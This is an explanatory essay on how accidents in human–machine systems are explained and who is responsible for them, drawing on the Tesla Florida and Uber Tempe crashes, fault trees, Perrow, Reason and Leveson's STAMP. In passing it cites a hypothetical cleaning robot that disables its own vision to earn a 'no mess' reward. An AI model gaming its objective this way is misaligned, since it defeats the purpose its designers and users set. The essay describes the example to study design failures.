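# Accidents in human–machine systems: where they arise and who answers for them

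## What a joint human–machine system is, and what counts as an accident

A semi-autonomous machine does part of a task and leaves the rest to a person. Cars that hold their lane, aircraft autopilots and software that recommends treatments to doctors all work this way. When such a machine and the people around it cause harm, investigators have to decide whether to investigate the machine, the person at the controls, the two together, or the company and the rules that brought them together. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about this, partly because they use "system", "accident" and "responsible" to mean different things.

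On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was steering itself along a road near Williston, Florida, while its driver was supposed to be watching. A truck crossed its path. Neither the car nor the driver braked, the car gave no warning, and the driver died. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) show how explanations of the crash differed depending on what was examined. Journalists looked at the software, which had failed to distinguish the white side of the truck from the sky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also looked at the driver and found that he relied too heavily on the automation and did not understand its limits. It also examined how the car and driver worked together, and found that the car judged his attention by his handling of the steering wheel, which was a poor way to keep him engaged.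 Raji and Dobbe look at the company, which in their view was in effect testing an unfinished product on public roads. These explanations are compatible, but they lead investigators to different people and different remedies.

### Components, operators and systems

A component is a device, a piece of software, a trained model or a person that forms part of a system. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the machine while it works. The usual definition of a system in safety engineering comes from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for finding dangers in a design before they do harm. It defines a system as a set of components that work as one towards a shared purpose. Leveson and Thomas add that the analyst chooses where the system ends, and they advise including whatever its designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, the system would then include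 a release of radioactive material but not the wind, even though the wind may determine how many people die.

A joint human–machine system consists of the people and machines that together carry out a task, studied as one unit; in the Florida accident, that is the car and its driver. A sociotechnical system also includes the organisations, rules and incentives that shape them, so it would include Tesla, its regulators and the commercial reasons for selling the feature when Tesla did. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define an "AI system" very broadly, including procurement, staff incentives and even political and economic forces. This goes well beyond what Leveson and Thomas advise, because no designer controls political and economic forces. A wide boundary includes causes that a narrow one misses, but it gives the investigator no obvious place to stop.

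### What the person is there to do

People fill three roles around semi-autonomous machines, and may change role within minutes. They can do the task themselves, with the machine helping. They can approve each action before it takes effect, as a doctor does when accepting or rejecting each treatment a program recommends. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". Or they can be "on the loop", supervising while the machine acts and stepping in if something goes wrong. The driver in Florida had this role.

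Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that systems that only make recommendations have fairly limited potential for harm, while systems that control things directly can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. That holds only if the person checks the recommendation. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe how a doctor may carry out a wrong recommendation in a complex case at a hospital where the wider culture encourages deference to AI. Supervising a machine can also be difficult, because an operator who has to intervene only when the machine cannot cope may carry a heavier mental load (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024, *What's my role?*). A person may therefore have less control in practice than their job title suggests.

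### Hazard, error and accident

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from everyone. In the Florida case, the hazard was that the car did not keep a safe distance from obstacles. Leveson and Thomas class "operator is distracted" and "brake failure" as possible causes of a hazard rather than hazards, and warn that an analyst who begins with one component's fault will easily overlook less obvious causes.

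An error is an act or omission by a person that departs from what the task, a rule or the person's own purpose required. A failure occurs when a machine does not perform a function that it should. Both definitions depend on a standard, which can be missing. The NTSB found that the Tesla could not recognise the coming crash. If nobody had specified that it should recognise a truck crossing its path, the software worked as specified even though the car hit the truck. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can come from working components that interact in unsafe ways, a possibility central to Leveson's theory of accidents.

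"Accident" has at least three uses. In safety engineering it means roughly an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss, the definition on Thomas's (2013) teaching slides. The topic page *Accidents* from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, also counts events that only had the potential to cause harm, which would include near misses. Leveson's 1995 textbook, as the safety researcher Peter Ladkin quotes it, describes an accident as unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". None of these definitions mentions fault. Leveson and Thomas avoid the word because industries disagree about what it means. They use "losses" instead, meaning anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive data.

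Amodei and colleagues define accidents more narrowly for AI, as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In such an accident, a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. Even with the right objective, it may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is learning. This definition suits a research agenda because each example leads back to a technical choice that somebody could improve.

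The definition fits the Florida crash less well. It covers the confusion of truck and sky but has no obvious place for the driver's misplaced trust or the weak check on his attention. Raji and Dobbe make this point and add that the carmakers' products were expected to fail at times, so "unexpected results" is a poor description. Their short workshop paper cannot show how common such crashes are, because they chose its few cases to match categories in the 2016 agenda. It does show that a definition tied to design can leave out causes that official investigators thought important.

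In ordinary speech, "accident" often means an event that is nobody's fault. For example, a child who has broken a vase might say "it was an accident", hoping for a lighter punishment.

### Does the word excuse people?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future, into accidents and misuse. He expects companies under competitive pressure to deploy dangerous systems recklessly, and argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better. He thinks "misuse" is no better, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

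Several readers answered that people are often blamed for accidents. Steven Byrnes cited the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant whose reactor partly melted down in 1979, which assigned plenty of blame despite having "accident" in its name. Rohin Shah cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and thought that "structural", the word Krueger prefers, sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point. But Olivier Coutu reported that people in road safety are giving up "accident" for the reason Krueger gives. The only evidence anyone in the exchange offered was examples of usage, which support both sides. Krueger later narrowed his complaint, objecting mainly to the use of "accident" and "misuse" as a pair that is supposed to cover everything.

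The history of road safety also suggests that treating accidents as isolated events can excuse the manufacturer. Kroll and colleagues recall Ralph Nader's 1965 book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the view, sponsored by the car industry, that crashes were isolated events. People who held this view usually blamed a reckless driver and ignored the car's design.

### Accident, misuse and structure

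Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the fullest case against the pair of terms in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, four years before Krueger's post. They observed that analysts had come to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where the technology behaves in unintended ways. Both categories, they argued, tend to direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, so policy concentrates on punishing the culprit or making the engineer more careful. They wanted analysts also to take a structural perspective, by asking how technology changes the situation people are in and how that situation pushes them towards risky choices. This perspective rests on the assumption that in many situations a change in one person's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the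 slope had become so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

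The example shows that anyone who looked only at the vision software would have missed the reasons for the crash. It does not show that changing one person's behaviour would have made no difference, since on this account an engineer who left the brake on would have saved a life. The structural claim has to be that other engineers under the same pressure would probably have turned the brake off too, and one crash cannot show whether that is true. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer their perspective as a complement to the other two, and the example supports little more than that.

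### Five senses of "responsible"

People who agree on what caused a crash can still mean different things when they discuss who was responsible for it. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish several meanings of "responsible". There are five if accountability is counted separately, and the Tempe crash can illustrate all of them.

| Sense | Meaning | Example from Tempe |
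|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Someone or something was a cause of the harm | The switched-off brake helped to bring about the death |
| Role responsibility | Someone has tasks or duties that come with a position | The safety driver had the job of watching the road |
| Moral responsibility | Someone deserves blame or praise for what happened | An engineer who foresaw the danger and freely switched off the brake would deserve blame |
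| Accountability | Someone must explain their conduct to a person or body that can judge it and impose consequences | Managers would have to explain their oversight of drivers to an authority that could stop the tests |
| Liability | Someone has a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty | The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment |

Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles the least. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In Tempe, one such set contained a pedestrian in the road, a disabled brake and a driver who was looking at her phone. If the brake had worked, the remaining conditions would not have been enough. The same is true if the driver had been attentive, provided that she could have stopped in time.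 The disabled brake and the distraction therefore both count as causes. The test does not rank them, and it applies to machines as well as people.

Moral responsibility has stricter conditions. The person must have been a cause of the harm, had a real choice and been able to foresee what would follow. To deserve blame, they must also have failed in a duty or fallen short of a reasonable standard of care. Porter and colleagues hold that today's AI systems cannot meet these conditions, because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and that the law does not treat these systems as persons who could be liable. Duties belong to people and institutions, even when a machine is assigned the task.

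Role responsibility can itself be unfair. A company may require a driver to take over the instant the car asks her to, but Porter and colleagues regard an instant takeover as unrealistic, and a duty nobody can perform is a poor basis for blame. Consequences were also uneven after the Tempe crash, where prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. Raji and Dobbe report that Uber's managers could review recordings of their drivers' behavior but rarely did, a lapse the NTSB linked to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

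Liability can also be separate from the other senses. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongs, and Ryan and colleagues note that this can happen even if the employer did nothing to cause them. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, but in the sense given in the table, being accountable for conduct means owing an explanation of it, and the explanation may show that the conduct was blameless.

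### Where the views part

These choices lead to two views of accidents. On the failed-component view, an investigator explains an accident by finding the part or person that did not perform as required. On the joint-system view, an accident is a condition of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact. People who hold different views can agree on every fact about the Florida crash and still disagree about whether the driver had enough control to prevent it. They also disagree about whether courts and the public put too much blame on the nearest human, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" when that person had little control over the system. A practical question is whether studying the whole system explains and prevents more accidents than looking for the broken part. Another open question is whether anyone still has to answer for the harm if the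 causes are spread across drivers, engineers, managers and regulators.

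## The case for finding the part or person that failed

Investigators who look for a failed part usually picture an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next, that ends in harm. A worn hose leaks, the brakes lose their fluid, and the car hits a wall. On this view, breaking one link is enough to prevent the next crash. Replacing the hose would do that, and nobody would have to understand everything about the car, its owner and the garage.

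### Dominoes and root causes

The American safety writer H. W. Heinrich gave an early and influential version of this argument in 1931, when he compared an accident to a row of falling dominoes. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), from the International Labour Organization, lists his five dominoes: the worker's ancestry and social environment, the worker's fault, an unsafe act together with a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. In his model, removing one domino keeps the ones after it from falling.

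According to Manuele (2011), a critic of his work, Heinrich attributed 88% of industrial accidents to people's unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and regarded the other 2% as unpreventable. The domino model gives no reason in itself to intervene with the worker rather than elsewhere. Early in his career, Heinrich put more weight on machine guards and physical conditions, and only later on what workers did. Manuele doubts that Heinrich's remedy for unsafe acts would work, because it relied on supervisors to apply psychology to their workers, and few supervisors would know how.

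A chain of causes can run back indefinitely, so an investigator needs a rule for where to stop, and root-cause analysis provides one. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1993) defines root causes as the fundamental causes whose correction would have prevented the event and will prevent it from happening again. It adds that people can typically correct them without further research. If a pump stops because a bearing seized, the bearing seized because nobody greased it, and nobody greased it because the maintenance schedule left it out, the investigator can stop at the schedule, which someone can readily correct. The current standard, DOE (2024), also aims to find deficiencies so that people can correct them. The search for a failed part can therefore go beyond the operator to a document or a manager, provided that there is something definite to correct.

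### Fault trees

Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong at once, and a single chain represents these badly. Engineers use a fault tree instead. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst begins with one unwanted event, such as the loss of all direct-current power at a plant, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. The faults can be human errors as well as broken equipment.

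Two kinds of junction, called gates, connect the events. Under an AND gate, the higher event happens only if all the lower ones do. In the handbook's example, the plant loses its direct-current power if both diesel generators and the battery fail. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because its hardware failed, because somebody closed it by mistake, or because somebody was testing it. Once the tree is complete, the analyst can work out the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of faults that lead to the unwanted event. A cut set with only one fault deserves immediate attention because that fault alone can cause the event.

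An analyst who has a probability for each fault at the bottom of the tree can also calculate the probability of the event at the top. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated its chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), the result was so low that NASA gave up such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had adopted them earlier, after Three Mile Island. Stamatelatos and colleagues credit these methods with uncovering weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed, including dangerous combinations of common and nearly harmless events. Although this praise comes from people who teach the method, it answers the complaint that anyone who looks for failed parts must look at them one at a time.

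### A worked example

Suppose that a car's software has to detect obstacles while a driver supervises it. The numbers that follow are illustrative. The software misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and a driver working alone misses one in 20. A collision happens only if both miss, so the two misses belong under an AND gate. If they are independent, meaning that a miss by the software makes a miss by the driver neither more nor less likely, the analyst can multiply:

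1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

In a million encounters, the software misses 1,000 obstacles. The driver catches 950 of them, and the car hits the other 50. The driver is much less reliable than the software but still makes the car twenty times safer, which is the basic argument for having a human supervise an automated system.

The calculation can also help a manufacturer decide what to repair. Suppose the brakes fail once in 100,000 encounters and this alone is enough to cause a collision. Brake failure then goes under an OR gate beside the double miss and adds ten collisions per million encounters, for a total of about 60. Perfect brakes would prevent these ten, while halving either the software's misses or the driver's would prevent about 25. The manufacturer can compare the costs of these improvements and start with the one that prevents the most collisions for the money.

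### Four reasons to look for what failed

Parts do break, and people can often fix them without reforming anything else. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes a simple case in its *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). A driver on an unfamiliar route went through a stop sign that was completely covered by overgrown branches and hit another car in the intersection. The local highway department and its budget may also have played a part, but cutting back the branches will make the next driver safer right away.

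The approach also offers a test with a definite answer. For each possible cause, the investigator asks whether the accident would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the "but for" test, and DOE's definition of a root cause uses the same idea. Without the branches, the driver would probably have seen the sign and stopped. Other people can check that judgement against the evidence more easily than they can check a claim that an organisation had a poor attitude to safety.

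The "but for" test has two well-known difficulties. If two faulty valves each let in enough water to flood a room, the room would still have flooded had either one worked, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The test that Porter and colleagues recommend handles this case better, because each valve is a necessary part of its own sufficient set of conditions. The "but for" test also finds too many causes. In another of NHTSA's cases, a young woman lost control of her SUV on a wet expressway and it rolled over. She was driving her brother home from a police station because he had run away three weeks earlier. If he had stayed at home, she would not have been on that road. His running away therefore counts as a cause under the test, but hardly anyone would want a court to make him pay for the crash.

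The law therefore requires a "but for" cause to be "proximate" too, meaning near enough to the harm that it is fair to hold someone liable. Courts often decide this by asking whether the person could have foreseen that kind of harm. A proximate cause doesn't have to be the most recent one. A company that sold defective brakes years before a crash may be a proximate cause of it, while the brother is not, even though he acted much later. A court needs a particular person or company before it can order anyone to pay, and an investigation that traces the accident to a defective part or a careless act makes one easier to find.

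People who expect to answer for their mistakes also have a reason to take more care, whether they are drivers tempted to look at a phone or engineers signing off a design. The predicted effect must vary from case to case, since no threat of punishment can make a driver react faster than is humanly possible. Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB and a critic of the habit of blaming drivers, accepted in a Streetsblog interview, *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), that individuals are responsible for making safe decisions. She wanted planners, designers, engineers and regulators to be accountable as well.

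### The 94% figure

The title of that interview refers to the best-known statistic about human error on the roads, which comes from the same NHTSA survey as the stop sign and the SUV. Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers listened to police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before the police cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, photographed the scene and recorded information on at least 600 points. The published results cover 5,471 crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and involved at least one light passenger vehicle that needed a tow. NHTSA weighted these to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

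The researchers treated every crash as a "simplified linear chain of events". They looked for the event that made the collision unavoidable, and then for the immediate reason for that event, which they called the "critical reason". This was often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one critical reason per crash, and assigned it to a driver in 5,096 crashes, to a vehicle in 130, and to the road or the weather in 135. They could not determine it in the remaining 110. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) gives the drivers' share after weighting as about 94%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. About 41% of the drivers' errors were failures to notice something, 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast, and 11% were poor control of the vehicle. Most of the rest involved sleep or fell into a miscellaneous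 group.

Choosing a single critical reason for each crash affects how vehicle defects are counted. In one case, a pickup truck was overtaking a minivan in the rain when its driver felt the rear end slip. The truck spun, hit a concrete wall and bounced back into the minivan. Both rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and NHTSA uses the case to illustrate a deficient vehicle. Yet the researchers recorded the tyres as an associated factor and gave the critical reason as a driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions, so the crash counts towards the drivers' total. Defects that were harder to see were even less likely to be counted. NHTSA notes that nobody inspected the vehicles in detail, and that the researchers mostly inferred mechanical problems from what was visible on the outside.

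In its 2008 report, NHTSA acknowledged that the choice of a critical reason "can be subjective", and in both documents it cautioned against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. But the agency then told the public on its website that 94% of serious crashes "are due to human error" and used this to promote automated vehicles, according to Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong*. Streetsblog reported that an NHTSA official told Congress much the same thing in July 2017. Homendy, who thought that repeating the figure was "almost letting everybody else off the hook", publicly objected in January 2022, and the agency removed it from its materials within days.

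The survey is more useful for its original purpose. Congress had asked for information to help engineers develop crash-avoidance devices, which have to work in the last seconds before a crash. For example, about 22% of the vehicles ran off the edge of the road, which helps in judging the value of electronic stability control. About 36% were turning or crossing at an intersection, where a car could warn its driver about a red light. A warning can help a tired driver whether or not she was to blame for being tired. The 94% figure is good evidence that the driver usually has the last chance to avoid a crash, but it doesn't tell us much about how the driver came to need that chance.

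### Repairing the model

Much of the work on AI safety applies the same method, treating the trained model as the part to examine and fix. Developers test a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and through "red teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. When they find a fault, they can train the model further or add a filter that blocks harmful output. Kroll and colleagues, who criticise this approach, describe it as an effort to make components more reliable. The research agenda of Amodei and colleagues, which uses a cleaning robot as an example, also takes this approach.

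The approach has advantages for software. Developers can repeat a test thousands of times before anybody gets hurt, and a single repair can reach everyone who uses the model, whereas retraining one driver does nothing for the others. Even Kroll and colleagues regard good results on such tests as necessary, and object only to treating them as proof of safety. One of their examples gives the failed-component view some support. A healthcare model was supposed to identify the patients who most needed extra care, but its developers had used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States had spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues treat this as an organisation's failure to perceive a risk, but the developers also chose a bad variable, and replacing it is an ordinary engineering repair.

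Repairing the model does less when the harm comes from how people use it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts crime. Developers may reduce bias in its predictions, but police officers still decide how to act on them and may continue to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests can then become training data for the next version of the model.

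### Two assumptions

According to Tesla, neither the software nor the driver noticed the trailer in the Florida crash, a double miss like the one in the worked example. The low probability of such a miss assumes that the parts fail independently. If the driver was relying too much on the automation, as the NTSB concluded, the calculation should not use the error rate of a driver working alone. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations often accept a low failure rate from a component's manufacturer and then ignore the risk. Fault trees can represent dependence, and Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to do so by defining the second event as "input B given the occurrence of A". But the analyst has to think of the connection first, and according to their handbook, a tree contains only the faults that its analyst finds credible.

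The view also assumes that an accident needs a failed part. If every part did what its designers required, a search for the broken one will find nothing to repair. Vesely and colleagues recognized this too, and distinguish a failure from a "fault", which includes a part working properly at the wrong moment. Their example is an early battle of the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer an order and then, as the situation changed, two amended versions, each with a different mounted messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong sequence, which made the battle go worse.

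## The case that the accident belongs to the whole system

All three of General Beauregard's messengers did their job, and anyone who had tested them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from the order in which they arrived, which was not a fact about any one of them. People who hold the joint-system view think that many accidents involving machines happen in a similar way. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers came to this view from different starting points, but their case rests on four premises:

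1. The people and machines in a system change how one another behave.
2. Because of this, tests of each part on its own do not show how well the whole will perform.
3. Some accidents happen when every part works as required, or when several failures combine that would have been harmless separately.
4. Organisations create the conditions in which people and machines work, often long before an accident.

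The modest conclusion is that investigators have to study the whole system to explain such accidents. The strong conclusion is that the accident is a property of the system and not of any component. An investigator who accepts only the modest conclusion can study the whole system and still attribute the accident to one component, such as bad brakes.

### How people and machines change one another

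Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, gave this view much of its vocabulary. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983), they argued that an analyst can't understand a person and a machine by mechanically breaking the pair into parts. They proposed the term "cognitive system" for anything that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. An operator works with a mental model of the machine. The machine also has an "image of the operator", which in practice means its designers' assumptions about the person who will use it. The Tesla in the Florida crash had a crude image of its driver, because it treated a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention.

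Hollnagel and Woods later wrote two books on what they called joint cognitive systems. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of both books, Bade (2008) reports that they describe people and machines in such systems as acting together rather than as two separate things that interact. They also warn that designers ignore the connections between systems at their peril.

In his 1995 paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins worked out an example in detail. As an airliner slows down to land, its crew has to extend panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, so that the wings keep producing enough lift. If the crew extends them too late, the aircraft may stall, and if they do it much too early, the fast air puts a heavy load on the panels. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they vary from flight to flight.

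On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the crew prepares for this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is not much else to do. One pilot reads the weight from a display and turns to the matching card in a booklet. For 122,000 pounds, the card lists a minimum of 227 knots with the panels in, 177 with only the slats out, and further speeds down to 128 for landing. Both pilots slide small markers called "speed bugs" to these speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials, and later they check each other's settings. As the aircraft slows, they don't have to recall any numbers, because they can watch the needle approach a marker and then extend the next panel.

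Pilots and researchers often call the markers memory aids. Hutchins disagrees, because the markers let pilots look instead of remember in some cases, but leave their own memories no better than before. He describes the markers as "part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds". He means that the crew makes a record inside the cockpit and uses it later, which doesn't require the cockpit to have a mind.

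Nobody planned some of the checks that pilots rely on. On the final approach, an orange marker shows the target speed, and one pilot has to speak up if the aircraft's speed differs from it by more than five knots. The base of the marker is about ten knots wide, so the pilot only has to see whether the needle points at any part of it. The engineer who wrote the specification for a similar instrument on the Boeing 757/767 told Hutchins that the specification did not state how wide the base should be. Another engineer could therefore make the marker narrower, meet every written requirement, and remove the check.

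The arrangement can also spread a mistake. If one pilot picks the card for the wrong weight, both may set their markers from it, and the two dials will match. To find the error, they would have to compare the card with the weight display a few inches above it.

Hutchins observed more than 100 flights and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, so his evidence is about a task that nearly always goes well. It strongly supports the claim that people and instruments shape one another's work, but it can't show how often that influence leads to an accident.

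### Why separate tests are not enough

In the worked example from the previous section, a car's software missed one obstacle in 1,000 and a driver working alone missed one in 20. If these misses were independent, both would miss once in 20,000 encounters. Now suppose that the driver has come to trust the software and pays less attention when it gives no warning. She misses half of the obstacles that the software misses:

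1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

The car now hits 500 obstacles in a million encounters, ten times as many as the manufacturer expected. Neither the software nor the driver would do any worse if tested alone. Even a record of every obstacle the driver missed on the road might look normal, because she could be missing the same number as before but more of the ones the software also misses.

| In a million encounters | Independent misses | Driver trusts the software |
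|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Driver misses | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both miss | 50 | 500 |

The manufacturer can work out from the separate miss rates of the driver and the software only that both miss at once somewhere between never and once in 1,000 encounters. Somebody has to observe the driver and the software together to narrow that range.

Trust is only one reason a person and a camera might miss the same thing. A pale trailer against a bright sky can be hard for both to see, even if the person is paying full attention. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better check on the driver's attention would do little about glare.

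Adding a person to check a machine's decisions can make the results worse than the machine's own. Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies* discusses mathematical models in which a machine makes a first decision and a person then confirms or rejects it. Performance depends on how readily the machine reports a problem, how busy the person is, and how the person monitors the machine. Suppose a program recommends the right treatment in 950 of 1,000 cases. A doctor corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but overrules 38 of its good recommendations. Together they get 68 cases wrong, 18 more than the program alone. Woods thought researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's answers. He also warned that people who can only accept or reject a machine's answer may end up always rejecting it, or no longer really deciding.

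A fault tree would give the right answer if it used the right failure probability for the driver, but the manufacturer could not have found that probability by testing her without the software.

### Small failures that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after Three Mile Island. In his 1984 book *Normal accidents*, he argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies with two features he called interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another. A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps have to follow a fixed order without delay, and trouble in one part spreads quickly.

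In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explains that complexity and tight coupling do not always go together. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it gives way, people can understand what has happened but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may not have time to work out what is going wrong.

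Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and this made matters worse. Over half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. He calls such an event a "normal" accident, meaning that the possibility is built into the system, even if it rarely happens.

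Three Mile Island is good evidence that individually manageable failures can combine into a serious accident. Some parts failed there, though, and clear examples of accidents in which every part worked are harder to find. Kroll and colleagues offer Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986. The operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and according to Kroll and colleagues, investigators found no specific component failure. Perrow disagrees, classing Chernobyl with the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes.

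The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Kroll and colleagues themselves mention that engineers had altered parts of the reactor's control rods and kept inadequate records, which many people would call a mistake. The Florida crash may be a better example, if the Tesla's software met its specification.

Perrow's word "inevitable" also needs qualifying. A nuclear plant is always complex and tightly coupled, but on most days it has no accident. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies his theory to aviation, points out that these features do not produce accidents by themselves. Small failures also have to occur in the wrong combination, and a plant's owners can know that this is possible without knowing how soon to expect it.

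### Weaknesses built in beforehand

The psychologist James Reason looked at what organisations do long before an accident. *It is time to talk about people*, an article on healthcare, describes his distinction between a "person approach", which blames whoever was closest to the error, and a "system approach", which considers everything that contributed to it. Reason's best-known idea is the latent condition, a weakness built into a system that does no harm until it combines with other events. Uber's engineers created one when they switched off the emergency brake on the car in the Tempe accident.

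Latent conditions work in two ways, according to *Simulation-based clinical systems testing for healthcare spaces*. Some make mistakes more likely, as when a hospital gives its staff inadequate equipment. Others leave a lasting gap in the defences, such as a flaw in the design of a building. Reason pictured these defences as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in his model as opening and closing at random.

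Kroll and colleagues criticise the assumption of randomness, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a hospital has three independent checks on each prescription, and each check misses one error in 100. All three will miss one error in a million. If the hospital then cuts its staff and each check misses one error in ten, all three will miss one in 1,000. The staff cut weakens all three checks at once, so a tenfold increase in each check's miss rate lets a thousand times as many errors through.

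Reason's model goes only part of the way towards a whole-system explanation. It includes managers and designers, but *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still classes it with Heinrich's dominoes as a chain of events. The review adds that the assumptions in an accident model shape what investigators find.

Finding a bad condition after an accident does not prove that it contributed. Perrow complains that investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene blame them for the accident, and nobody looks at other plants that had A and B but no accident. The missing cause may be some condition C. In one of his examples, two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear and the helicopters were following an announced flight plan. The researcher Scott Snook traced the shooting to many small mistakes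 and to mismatches between organisations. But only one sortie in more than 1,000 had gone wrong in this way, and Perrow regards the hundreds of remedial steps that followed as largely irrelevant.

### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, co-author of *STPA Handbook*, replaced the chain-of-events model of accidents with one based on control, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, engineers first decide what must never happen and express this as safety constraints, such as a rule that a car must keep a safe distance from obstacles. Under this model, accidents happen when people, machines and organisations do not enforce the constraints adequately.

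The basic unit of the theory is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a process, then uses feedback and a model of the process to decide what to do next. Dobbe, who explains Leveson's work for readers interested in AI, writes that control requires a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of the process. The Florida crash involved two controllers.

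| Condition | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep a safe distance from obstacles | Step in when the software could not cope |
| Action | Could brake | Could brake or steer |
| Observation | Did not distinguish the trailer from the sky | Did not notice the trailer |
| Model | Did not represent a truck crossing ahead | Overestimated what the software could handle |

Both controllers could have braked, so the problem was in what they observed and in their models of the situation. Leveson thinks accidents often happen because a controller's model does not match the process. The controller may then do something unsafe, fail to do something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. In Florida, neither controller took the necessary action of braking.

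Tesla controlled the conditions under which a driver could leave the steering to the car, and regulators had some control over Tesla. Leveson calls these levels of control, with the commands and feedback that pass between them, a control structure. An investigator can therefore ask what Tesla knew about how people used the feature, just as she would ask what the driver could see. Control can also come from a physical barrier, or from a workplace culture in which people report problems.

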